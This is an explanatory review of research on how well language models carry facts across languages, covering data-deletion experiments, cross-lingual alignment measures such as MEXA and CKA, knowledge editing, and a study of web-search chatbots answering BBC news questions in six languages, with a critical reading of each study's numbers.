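Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen people, places and other subjects. Any facts about those subjects that this model could produce in Persian therefore had to come from English.

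The test covered 500 facts about these subjects, with five possible answers for each. The wrong answers were plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. The table shows the model's accuracy in Persian, separated by whether it got the same fact right in English.

| Persian text used in training | Facts right in English (%) | Facts wrong in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 24.1 |
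| All | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| All except sentences naming the subject and the answer together | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All except sentences naming the subject | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| All except random sentences about other things | 61.6 | 30.1 |

With every mention of the subjects removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9 percent of the facts it got right in English and 24.4 percent of those it got wrong in English. Some facts being easier than others can't explain most of this gap, because the gap was almost zero for the model without Persian training. Having less text can't explain the low scores either, because deleting a similar amount of unrelated text didn't lower the scores.

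The 39.9 percent includes lucky guesses. If the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the facts that did not transfer, only about one in five of the facts it got right in English reached Persian. Some of the correct English answers were also guesses, so the share of facts it had learned in English that reached Persian is probably somewhat higher.

Transfer was more common for famous subjects. In Persian, the model scored close to chance on subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and 46 to 51 percent on those with 100,000 to 10 million. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with about 196,000 for internationally known ones. Of the 24 Persian-related facts the model got right in English, it also got 6 (25 percent) right in Persian, though this sample is small. It did no better than chance on Persian-related facts in English, so there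 was little knowledge to transfer.

The deletion also removed the subjects' names from the Persian text, so the model had to connect an unfamiliar Persian spelling to an English name. To allow for this, Oji and colleagues trained another version, replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the names. It did worse, with 28 percent of all Persian answers correct compared with 32 percent. Familiarity with a name was evidently not enough, though they suggest that the repetitive sentences may have harmed the model.

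The experiment shows that facts about a subject can transfer to a language even when the model has seen no text about that subject in that language. But the model has 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the low transfer rate may not hold for commercial chatbots.

### What an exposure in another language is worth

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) controlled training even more closely by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed texts stating these facts into the training data of two-language models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the set of facts covered every combination of these counts.

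They then estimated how much accuracy the model gained from each appearance of a fact. For questions in Arabic, the measure is:

value of English exposure = 100 × (gain in Arabic per English appearance ÷ gain in Arabic per Arabic appearance)

When a model with 360 million parameters read a fact in English or Arabic, this helped it answer in the other language only 0.9 percent as much, on average, as reading the fact in that other language did. For English and Russian, the average was 1.9 percent. In an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9 percent, so the model would need to read a fact about 17 times in one language to gain as much as from one reading in the other.

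These values may help explain why only famous facts reach other languages. If an English mention has 0.9 percent of the effect of a mention in the other language, 196,000 English mentions would equal about 1,800 in that language, and 284 would equal fewer than three. The comparison is rough because a mention of a subject may not state the fact in question, and repetition helps less as a fact becomes familiar.

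To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. The copies had the same words and grammar, but each copy's tokens had different ID numbers, as if they belonged to unrelated vocabularies. Almost nothing the model learned in one copy transferred to the other, even at 7 billion parameters. A barrier can therefore arise without differences in grammar or culture.

Replacing each Arabic word with its English equivalent, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the value from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help, and a shuffled dictionary that paired words of different meanings helped very little, so the two languages have to share tokens that mean the same thing.

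This is the strongest evidence for a real barrier, because the researchers knew exactly what text each model was trained on. But they trained only fairly small models, on two languages at a time, and tested only simple facts. ECLeKTic's results suggest that facts transfer much better in large commercial models, perhaps because those models are trained on far more text and can reason before answering.

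### The effect of script and of names

On ECLeKTic, models lose fewer facts between languages that share a script. In the 2025 results for Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was good among the seven languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the other six. Scores for single pairs of languages are unreliable because they rest on so few questions. The best score, 100 percent from German to Indonesian, is based on only 16 German questions. The worst, 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese, probably means 4 correct answers out of 17.

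Larger comparisons support the pattern. Bajpai and colleagues found an average HAT score of 79 percent between languages that share a script and 62 percent between languages that do not. Sharing a script made almost no difference in mathematics or in academic questions that require reasoning.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a set of local questions in 31 languages. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of script from question difficulty and from how well each model reads each language. A shared script added 12 points to accuracy on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo, while a shared language family added no detectable gain.

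Asking in the source language also gave no advantage once script and reading ability were accounted for. If facts stayed locked in the language in which a model learned them, the model should have done better on a German question in German than in Italian or Indonesian. The result suggests a barrier between scripts rather than between languages. On ECLeKTic, though, "same script" mostly means the Latin alphabet, so other things shared by the seven languages that use it could contribute to the effect.

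The script effect probably occurs because names are written differently in different scripts. "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German and Indonesian, but in Hindi or Korean it is spelled by sound. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by inserting the name in its source language at the start of three models' reasoning. Accuracy was an average of 2.1 points higher than with a similar opening without the name when the question and source languages used different scripts, and 0.5 points higher when they used the same one.

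Piratla and colleagues found a much larger effect with Gemini 2.0 models. When they put the original names into otherwise translated questions, the models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy lost between source and target languages. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

The name may not explain all of the improvement. Using "सर्वधर्म" in a German question would also indicate that the answer probably comes from Hindi text, and naming the source language alone raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success by 7 points. Part of the gap could also come from the test. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so a translated question may be ambiguous even to a person who knows the answer.

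The failure of Latin spelling in the experiment by Gaber and colleagues is compatible with this account, because they used a system that converts Arabic letter by letter. Arabic normally omits short vowels, so most names would still have looked different from their English forms.

### Noisy answers instead of a barrier

Piratla and colleagues suggest instead that the model can access the fact in the target language but answers less consistently. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gave 1992 as the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, but in Hebrew it often gave the wrong year. If the model could not access the fact in Hebrew, the wrong years should be arbitrary, whereas if it were only less certain, they should scatter around 1992.

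To separate noise from consistent error, Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then averaged the answers, which removes the noise but leaves the consistent error. For answers in words, they first converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. As they averaged more answers, the results in the source and target languages moved closer together. For about 90 percent of ECLeKTic questions, they could no longer tell them apart, and they conclude that most of the gap is noise.

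That figure probably overstates the case. The researchers averaged the answers from all 11 target languages before comparing them with the source, so a consistent error in Hebrew could go unnoticed if the Spanish and French answers were good. Sensible guesses can also average close to the right year even if the model doesn't know it. When Piratla and colleagues removed the randomness from Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti, it gave 1986 every time, although its usual answers averaged almost exactly 1992. They attribute this to a distortion caused by that setting, but it could also mean that the model's most probable answer was wrong.

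The second test avoids the problem of mixed languages. It uses the questions whose answer is a year and compares a model's most common answer in the source language with its most common answer in each target language. The more consistent the model's answers were in the source language, the more often the two answers matched. This fits the noise account, but the facts a model answers most consistently may also be famous ones that appeared in its training data in several languages.

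Other findings support the idea that models often store facts they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 models that does not focus on differences between languages, attributes more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's factual errors to failed recall rather than missing knowledge. Leading models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of facts directly, but only 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. In the tests by Bajpai and colleagues, reasoning cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap between source and target languages from 13 points to 6. Reasoning also improved results in the source language, but by less.

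Showing a model the same question in several languages also helps. Piratla and colleagues added five translations, none in the script of the source language. GPT-5's overall success rose from 50.9 to 54.8 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7 to 35.7 percent. (They call this measure a "transfer score", but their formula calculates overall success.) The extra versions may reduce noise, or one may contain a spelling of the name that the model recognises.

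Noise and a barrier between languages could both explain the errors. Piratla and colleagues describe what the errors look like but say they don't know why answers are less stable in the target language. One cause could be that, as Gaber and colleagues measured, exposure to a fact in a foreign language adds little to what a model learns. If seeing a fact a thousand times in Hindi helps a model answer in Hebrew only as much as seeing it ten times in Hebrew, the model may not learn the fact well enough to give the same answer in Hebrew every time. A user who asks once would still get a wrong answer, and might discover that the answers disagree only by asking several times.

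## Whether similar internal representations make answers more accurate

Some researchers look inside the model for the cause of these unstable answers. They hypothesize that a model will recall a fact more reliably in Hebrew if its internal state for the Hebrew question resembles its state for the same question in English.

### How researchers score the similarity

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. To compare a sentence with its translation, researchers pick a layer and average the token vectors into one vector per sentence. They usually compare the two sentence vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

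A high similarity between a sentence and its translation means little by itself, because in some languages unrelated sentences are almost as similar. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, therefore count how often the translation is the closest match:

alignment score = sentence pairs that are each other's closest match ÷ all sentence pairs

In symbols, for n sentence pairs:

μ = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i]

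Here cᵢⱼ is the similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in English, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An invented example with three Hindi sentences and their English translations:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi 1 | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hindi 2 | 0.72 | **0.80** | 0.85 |
| Hindi 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | **0.88** |

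The first and third pairs pass. The second fails, because Hindi 2 is closer to English 3 than to its own translation, so the score is 2 out of 3. The translated pairs have an average similarity of 0.86, only 0.16 higher than the unrelated pairs' average of 0.70. A pair would pass by chance one time in five with three sentences, but only one time in 199 with the 100 sentences that Kargaran and colleagues took from their main collection.

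Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of sentences instead. It measures how similar each sentence is to every other in the same language, then scores how well the two languages' patterns of similarity match, from 0 to 1. If sentences about trains lie close together and far from sentences about bread in both languages, CKA is high, even if no sentence lies near its translation.

Models can therefore score high on one measure and near zero on the other. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. The average CKA was 0.71, but the translation was the closest match for only 0.2 percent of sentences. On one collection of sentences, CKA averaged 0.78 for correct translations and 0.17 after the researchers shuffled the pairs so that their meanings no longer matched.

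Kargaran and colleagues found that their alignment score predicts test results well. Across nine models and two collections of sentences, its average correlation with results on reading comprehension and exam questions in different languages was 0.90. But languages with more training text probably have both better alignment and better results, so the correlation doesn't show that improving alignment would improve results. The tests were also multiple choice, so the models couldn't invent an answer.

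### Models that keep facts separate by language

The best evidence linking separate representations to invented facts comes from *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, by Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They created two miniature languages, each a set of sentence patterns about where and when people were born and died. The languages shared names, places and years but no other words. Models with about 2 million parameters learned thousands of these facts. Depending on the experiment, between 0 and 30 percent of the facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one.

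The models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the language in which they learned them, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. A model could give someone's correct birthplace in one language and name the wrong city in the other. One model gave every year correctly in the other language, but not every city.

Blum and colleagues then examined each model's internal state just before it named the city or year. Their unification score compares these states for sentences about the same fact, dividing their similarity across the two languages by their similarity within one language. A score near 1 means the state depends on the fact and hardly at all on the language. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. When the team used it to choose the best of many training runs, it worked about as well as a small test in the other language.

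They think the separation starts early in training, when a model has not yet learned the facts and has to guess. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, recognising Spanish helps the model guess better. A model that learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts tends to store the facts separately for each language. Separate storage should be more likely when the languages discuss different things and when they are easy to distinguish, for example by their scripts.

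Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, the team added new facts so that each city and year was equally common in both languages, or added the same facts so that the differences in frequency widened. Transfer was worse when the differences were wider. In the second, the models read text letter by letter, which makes it harder to recognise a language from a single token. Transfer was better when both languages used lower-case letters than when one used capitals. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, made no difference.

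The explanation fits the experiment by Oji and colleagues, in which few facts transferred from English to Persian, which has a different script and whose texts tend to cover different subjects. Unfamiliar spellings of names may not be the only cause, because facts also failed to transfer between the miniature languages, where every name was spelled identically.

There is less support for Blum and colleagues' suggestion that a larger vocabulary worsens transfer by making languages easier to tell apart. Ai and colleagues compared two similar models with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens, and the one with the larger vocabulary was slightly more consistent across languages.

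The correlation of 0.97 could also have arisen because the share of facts that appeared in both languages raised both accuracy and the unification score. That share correlated strongly with accuracy too. The experiments show that the right training data produces both unified representations and correct answers. They can't show that the representations cause the correct answers, because the team changed only the training data, not the representations directly.

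### Whether matching names is enough

Liu and colleagues measured alignment from models' outputs, because they consider scores based on internal states too loosely related to what a model writes. They took 2,619 facts in 17 languages and asked 12 open models to translate the names in each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". They then asked for the facts and compared the results for all 136 pairs of languages.

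When a model could not translate either name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Language pairs with better translation of the subject's name also had higher consistency, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model.

In the better models, however, failure to translate names explains very few of the errors. Gemma 3 12B passed the name test for more than 99 percent of facts but gave the right answer in both languages for only 64 percent. The test is lenient, since one correct translation out of four is enough to pass. Some of the remaining 36 percent are unrelated to transfer, because Gemma's average accuracy of 73 percent implies that it was right in only one language for about 18 percent of facts and wrong in both for another 18 percent.

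Adding the English name in brackets after the original one helped every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Accuracy with the original question (%) | Accuracy with the English name added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 56 |

OLMo learned mostly from English text, so an English name could help it most. Liu and colleagues found that, in the intermediate layers, the right answer ranked higher among the possible next tokens when the question included the English name. This suggests that the name helps the model find the fact as well as phrase the answer. For a strongly multilingual model, though, a gain of 3 points leaves most errors uncorrected.

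### Whether better alignment improves other tasks

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on seven tasks in 18 languages, giving them four worked examples in one language and then a task in another. CKA between the two languages' representations in the model's last layer predicted performance much better than similarity in grammar, sound or ancestry, although the strength of the relationship varied by task and model.

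"Transfer" in this study means learning how to do a task from examples in another language, which differs from recalling a fact. Most tasks were problems such as recognising paraphrases or sorting texts by topic. CKA also can't explain one of the study's main results, that Thai, Telugu and Bengali worked well as the language of the examples but scored low as the language of the task, while English and Spanish showed the reverse. CKA between Thai and English is the same in either direction, so it can't predict which should supply the examples. CKA did not correlate strongly with how often a model replied in the language the user had requested.

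A more direct test is to improve alignment and measure the effect. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) did this in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* with XLM-R, an encoder that turns text into representations but doesn't write answers. They trained it to give translations more similar representations in four language pairs, such as English and Kazakh. They then used English examples to train it to label parts of speech or sort sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages.

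The results are better than the title suggests, but aligning whole sentences improved accuracy substantially only when the model was not retrained for the task. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of the aligned model, aligning whole sentences raised accuracy in topic sorting from 72 percent to between 82 and 87 percent, while aligning only individual words lowered it by 6 to 20 points. When they retrained the whole model, the version without extra alignment reached 88 percent, and aligning whole sentences changed that by no more than a point.

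Veitsman and colleagues explain the mixed results by comparing gradients, the directions in which each kind of training pushes the model's parameters. If two gradients point the same way, progress on one goal helps with the other, and if they are at right angles, it has no effect on the other. The gradients were often nearly at right angles or partly opposed for part-of-speech labelling but more compatible for topic sorting, so the benefit of closer representations depends on the task.

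Neither task involves recalling facts, so these results don't contradict those from the miniature languages. The scores also measure different things, since Blum and colleagues compared internal states for the same facts they tested, at the point where the model was about to answer, while Veitsman and colleagues used general sentences and word lists. A model could process everyday sentences in Kazakh and English very similarly and still fail to connect the two spellings of an obscure person's name.

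### Changing the internal states directly

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its factual answers change. Ai and colleagues took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of …" and replaced the subject with its name in Tamil or Arabic. They then copied some of the model's internal activity from the all-English version into the mixed one. This made the two outputs more alike in the larger encoder model but not in the smaller one. In the Llama family, it had an effect in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 8-billion one.

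The measure was agreement with the model's English output, so a successful intervention of this kind would reproduce the English mistakes as well as the correct answers.

Editing a fact gives a clearer test because the researchers choose the new answer. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed facts in Llama 3.1 8B using only English, then tested them in four other languages. The table shows how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, for two editing methods (ROME and AlphaEdit) and two sets of facts (zsRE and CounterFact).

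| Method and facts | English (%) | German (%) | Hindi (%) | Urdu (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 97 | 90 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| ROME, CounterFact | 51 | 73 | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| ROME, zsRE | 76 | 83 | 63 | 61 | 51 |

In each row, the edits had much less effect in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese than in German. Even the lower figures may overstate how well the edits transfer. With ROME, the English edits seemed to work better in German than in English, which is hard to explain by transfer alone. The model may have lacked some of the original facts in German and may already have been more likely to give the new answer before the edit.

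Verma and colleagues traced the losses to two causes. First, the edit's signal only partly reaches questions in other languages, because an edit takes effect when the model's internal state resembles its state for the English question. By their measure, at most about 40 percent of the signal reached German questions, and less than 8 percent reached Hindi or Urdu ones. Second, the internal change that produces the new answer in Hindi differs in direction from the one that produces it in English, so there would be a loss even if the whole signal arrived.

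They then trained the model to make its representations of different languages more similar. More of the signal reached the other languages, but the edits transferred only somewhat better, so the second problem remained largely unsolved. The model also did worse on some other tasks.

This is the most direct evidence that better alignment helps with facts, though the benefit was modest. It may not fully apply to facts that a model learns in ordinary training. Verma and colleagues point out that the layer where an editing method writes a fact isn't necessarily where the model stores it.

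### Moving facts between separately trained models

Zhou and colleagues asked whether languages have to share a model for their representations to match. They used small, 125-million-parameter models, each trained on a single language. An English model and a French one shared no parameters, vocabulary or training text, yet their sentence patterns were similar.

The researchers then used several thousand translated sentences to find a single rotation that turned one model's representations towards the other's. After the rotation, the closest match to a sentence was its translation 89 percent of the time, up from 0.2 percent. More flexible conversions did slightly worse on this measure.

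To test whether the match was useful, the researchers took the English model's internal state for "France" in "The capital of France is", rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of the country name in a question about another capital. In 85 percent of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the country in the English prompt, here Paris. Across five languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the figure was between 66 and 85 percent. Inserting a state from the same model, with no change of language, gave 76 to 98 percent, and inserting random numbers gave about 50 percent.

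Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction. But their measure counts any rise in the probability of Paris as a success, even if another city remains the most probable answer. It is also unclear how much knowledge the rotation carried, because the inserted state may have represented only "France", with "Paris" coming from the German model's own training. Testing a fact that appeared only in the English model's training text would settle the question.

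Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that a high CKA score is weak evidence of shared knowledge. The English and German models had a CKA of 0.82, but the German model could not answer from text that only the English model was trained on. Their representations are similar presumably because German and English texts describe the same world in similar ways. A multilingual chatbot could likewise represent two languages similarly but store different facts in each.

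The result is more encouraging for developers because, if a simple rotation can make one model's concepts usable in another, the two languages' ways of representing countries are not fundamentally incompatible. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such rotations to link separate models for different languages, but they have not yet tested the method on low-resource languages.

### When the score reflects the measuring tool

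A score can change for reasons unrelated to alignment. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using a model's internal state. Probes trained on one language did worse on languages with more distant grammars, as expected if distant languages share less structure.

But probes trained on Hindi, Urdu, Turkish or Arabic did no better than guessing, even when tested in the same language. These were also four of the five languages with the most distant grammars. Excluding them weakened the correlation between distance and transfer from −0.66 to −0.47. This also removed most of the large distances, so Rahbar could not determine how much of the original trend came from bad probes.

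CKA has a similar weakness. In a second experiment, Rahbar trained a model to match brain scans of people's responses to 627 sentences, and CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When each scan was paired with the wrong sentence, the same training still raised CKA to 0.31, so most of the increase had nothing to do with what the sentences meant. A developer who reports that new training has raised CKA between two languages should repeat the training with shuffled translations.

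Shuffling also matters when comparing languages. In the middle layer of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, CKA with English was nearly the same for Swahili (0.82) and Amharic (0.81). When the sentences were shuffled so that they no longer matched, it fell to 0.24 for Swahili but only to 0.41 for Amharic, half its original score. Similar raw scores therefore don't show that the two languages are equally well aligned with English.

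Rahbar's last warning is that language pairs are not statistically independent. Seventeen languages can form hundreds of pairs, but each language appears in many of them. One of Rahbar's results looked highly significant when each pair counted as a separate data point (p = 0.0006) but was not significant when each language did (p = 0.155). Liu and colleagues also calculated significance from pairs of 17 languages. Their correlations are strong and may well survive a stricter test, but the published p-values overstate their certainty.

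### What a high score says about whether answers are true

An alignment score measures how similarly a model processes two languages, and it is calculated without reference to correct answers. A model that had learned the wrong date for the Sarwadharma inscription and gave it in every language could still have perfectly aligned representations.

A low alignment score is more informative than a high one. Models trained on the miniature languages failed to transfer facts when they represented the languages separately, and the larger models rarely gave two correct answers when they could not match the names. If a model's representations of Hausa sentences hardly match those of their English equivalents, there is good reason to doubt that it can use in Hausa what it learned in English. It may still answer well about subjects covered in its Hausa training data.

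This makes the scores useful for screening languages that have no tests of their own, and a developer could use them to decide where to test first. Kargaran and colleagues need only about 100 translated sentences, and they collected Bible verses in 1,401 combinations of language and script, far more than any set of factual questions covers. Someone still has to write questions in each language and check the replies to find out whether the answers are true.

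## The view that web search is the main source of error

A chatbot that searches the web can look a fact up instead of recalling it, so how the model stores facts in different languages should matter less. Suzgun and colleagues, who tested six chatbots on fresh news, argue that when such a chatbot answers wrongly, its search has usually returned the wrong page or nothing useful.

### Same-day news in six languages

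On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, which were US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of one another. Gemini 3 Flash used the articles to write 25 five-option questions a day in each language, on details such as how many people had to leave a flooded Moroccan city. The chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with their own web search switched on.

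| Chatbot | English (%) | Average of French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish (%) | Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 97 | 90 |
| Grok 4 | 97 | 97 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96 | 91 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 71 | 55 |

All six did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79.3 percent. Their averages in the other languages ranged from 88.9 percent in French to 91.3 percent in English. With 350 questions per language, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

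Users rarely get five options to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points, from 87 percent to about 70. Gemini 3 Pro lost the least (11 points) and GPT-4o mini the most (22). GPT-5 lost 32 points in Arabic, although with the options it had scored almost as well in Arabic as in English. The Arabic figure comes from only 25 questions, but it raises the possibility that multiple choice hides some gaps between languages.

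### How the researchers classified the errors

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories by majority vote:

| Category | Share of errors (%) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8 | The search found little or nothing relevant |
| Source divergence | 32.7 | The chatbot used a relevant source that gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2 | The chatbot found the right information but garbled its final answer |
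| Inference override | 8.2 | The chatbot preferred its own reasoning to what it had found |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5 | The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3 | The chatbot misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8 | The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5 | The chatbot dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" |

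The first two categories make up 71.5 percent of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would improve accuracy more than better models would. They also say that chatbots almost always answer correctly once they find the right source.

The exact shares are uncertain. All three judges chose the same category for only 54.5 percent of the errors. For 9.4 percent, each chose a different category, and the researchers used a fixed order of priority to pick one. The researchers have not yet compared the judges' choices with a person's.

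The choice of subject also made it likely that most errors would be attributed to search. The events happened after the models' training ended, so the chatbots had to search or guess. In a test of older facts, the models could also make errors in recalling what they learned in training, so search might account for a smaller share of the errors.

Some of the errors are not hallucinations. For example, when asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 submitted option A, the Ministry of External Affairs, but then correctly explained that the answer was option D, the Cabinet Secretariat.

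### The merchant mariner question

One of the Hindi errors shows how a chatbot can give a wrong answer that its source supports:

1. A BBC Hindi article stated that 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners are Indian.
2. Gemini 3 Flash turned this into a Hindi question, with 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15 percent as the options.
3. GPT-5 searched the web but did not use the Hindi article. English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10 to 12 percent, and GPT-5 cited an Indian maritime news site, sagarsandesh.in.
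4. It replied in Hindi that the figure was about 10 percent, and the scoring program marked this wrong.

GPT-5's answer is faithful to the source it used, but wrong according to the answer key, which comes from a different source. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong".

However, 10 percent is probably not factually wrong. The question gave the date, 9 February 2026, but did not mention the BBC article. *Maritime SheEO Conference* (2025), a presentation by India's Directorate General of Shipping, had put the share at about 12 percent three months earlier. News On AIR's *India becomes world’s second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026) gives 12.16 percent, up from 5.2 percent in 2015. GPT-5's answer was therefore closer to the official figure than the answer key was. The BBC may have used an older number or counted a different group of workers.

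GPT-5's answer to an Arabic question is a clearer example of a real error. BBC Arabic reported that authorities had to evacuate about 180,000 people, 70 percent of the population, from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods. GPT-5 answered 50,000 and cited two articles with English headlines, which may have dated from earlier in the floods. Since 50,000 was not among the options, it chose 10,000, which matched neither BBC Arabic's figure nor the one it had found.

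The source divergence category includes both kinds of case. In another example, the BBC said that the TV series *Dawson's Creek* averaged "about six million" viewers. Grok calculated 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season, chose five million and was marked wrong. The 32.7 percent therefore includes some answers that merely disagree with the BBC, and the study doesn't show how many.

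### Why Hindi did worse

Suzgun and colleagues think that searches for Hindi questions often miss the Hindi article and find an English page on the same subject instead. Chatbots from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions in Hindi, which suggests a shared weakness. The chatbots also cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

The best evidence that search is the main source of error comes from tests with search turned off, in which GPT-5's accuracy fell by 31 points in English but by as little as 15 in Hindi. Subtracting these drops from its scores with search leaves about 58 percent in English and 60 percent in Hindi. GPT-5 could therefore work out or guess about as many answers in Hindi as in English, but search helped it only about half as much in Hindi. The two sets of questions were different, so the Hindi ones may have been easier to guess.

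The switch to English pages explains the gap less convincingly. Using a source with different details accounted for a similar share of errors in Hindi (38.5 percent) and French (39.5 percent), yet accuracy in French was almost 10 points higher. Hindi had more errors of this kind mainly because it had more errors overall.

The researchers' own examples are also mixed. They give five errors on non-English questions to illustrate the switch to English, but GPT-5 cited a Russian-language outlet for the Russian question and a Turkish newspaper for the Turkish one. The French question asked about land in Florida that a formerly enslaved Senegalese woman administered from 1813. Grok found the right figure, 5 acres (about 2 hectares), in English sources but answered with a later grant of 350 acres, so the error came after the search.

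Several features of the test could have widened the gap. BBC Hindi published more stories about local events, transport and education, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. When the researchers compared only education questions, the Hindi gap shrank but did not disappear. They sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages more than it would in India. The BBC blocks some AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which probably matters most for local stories that few other outlets cover. Asking the Hindi questions in English as well would have shown how much of the difficulty came from the language.

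Using Gemini 3 Flash to write the questions affects the ranking of chatbots more than it affects the gap. Gemini 3 Flash came first, less than a point ahead of Grok, and Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that its phrasing of the questions may have raised its score by about that much.

### What the Hindi gap says about other languages

Average accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of English. For well-covered news, the study therefore contradicts the general claim that chatbots with search do worse outside English. The number of speakers was also a poor guide to accuracy, since Hindi has more than any of those four. But all six languages have large news industries, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy in Hausa or Icelandic.

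*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) also found no general penalty for asking questions in Portuguese rather than English. It tested 14 models on 52 questions, each written in both languages, that require gathering many facts from the web, such as all the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. The models used the same search tool and answered each question three times, and GPT-4.1 checked their answers against a list of required facts. On average, the models supplied 69 percent of the facts in English and 68 percent in Portuguese. Eight of the 14 did slightly better in Portuguese.

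Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, scoring 83 percent in English and 73 percent in Portuguese. When Almeida and colleagues let it delegate the searching to several assistant models, it scored 83 and 82 percent. The search tool was the same both times, so the original 10-point gap must have come from how the model organised its work.

### False details in the question

Suzgun and colleagues also tested what happens when the user is mistaken. They changed one detail in each of 100 English questions about recent news and added a sixth option, such as "none of the above". One question referred to the death of Jesse Jackson Jr. at 84 and asked for his birth name, but the man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 looked up the son and gave his name without pointing out the mistake.

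| Chatbot | Chose the right option (%) | Pointed out or corrected the false detail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 |

On ordinary questions from the same days, these four chatbots were right 88 to 96 percent of the time, so their searches could usually find the relevant news. A false detail in a question can send a search to the wrong page, as it did with Jesse Jackson Jr. But search can't explain all of the drop in accuracy, because Claude often noticed the false detail and still chose a wrong option. Grok more often reached the right answer, sometimes without mentioning the false detail.

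Chatbots did much better on the false claims in ISD's election study than on the BBC questions, but many of ISD's claims were old and well known, while the BBC questions contained small errors about events a few days old. The test of these small errors was only in English, so it can't show whether false details reduce accuracy more in Hindi.

### The model's part in a search

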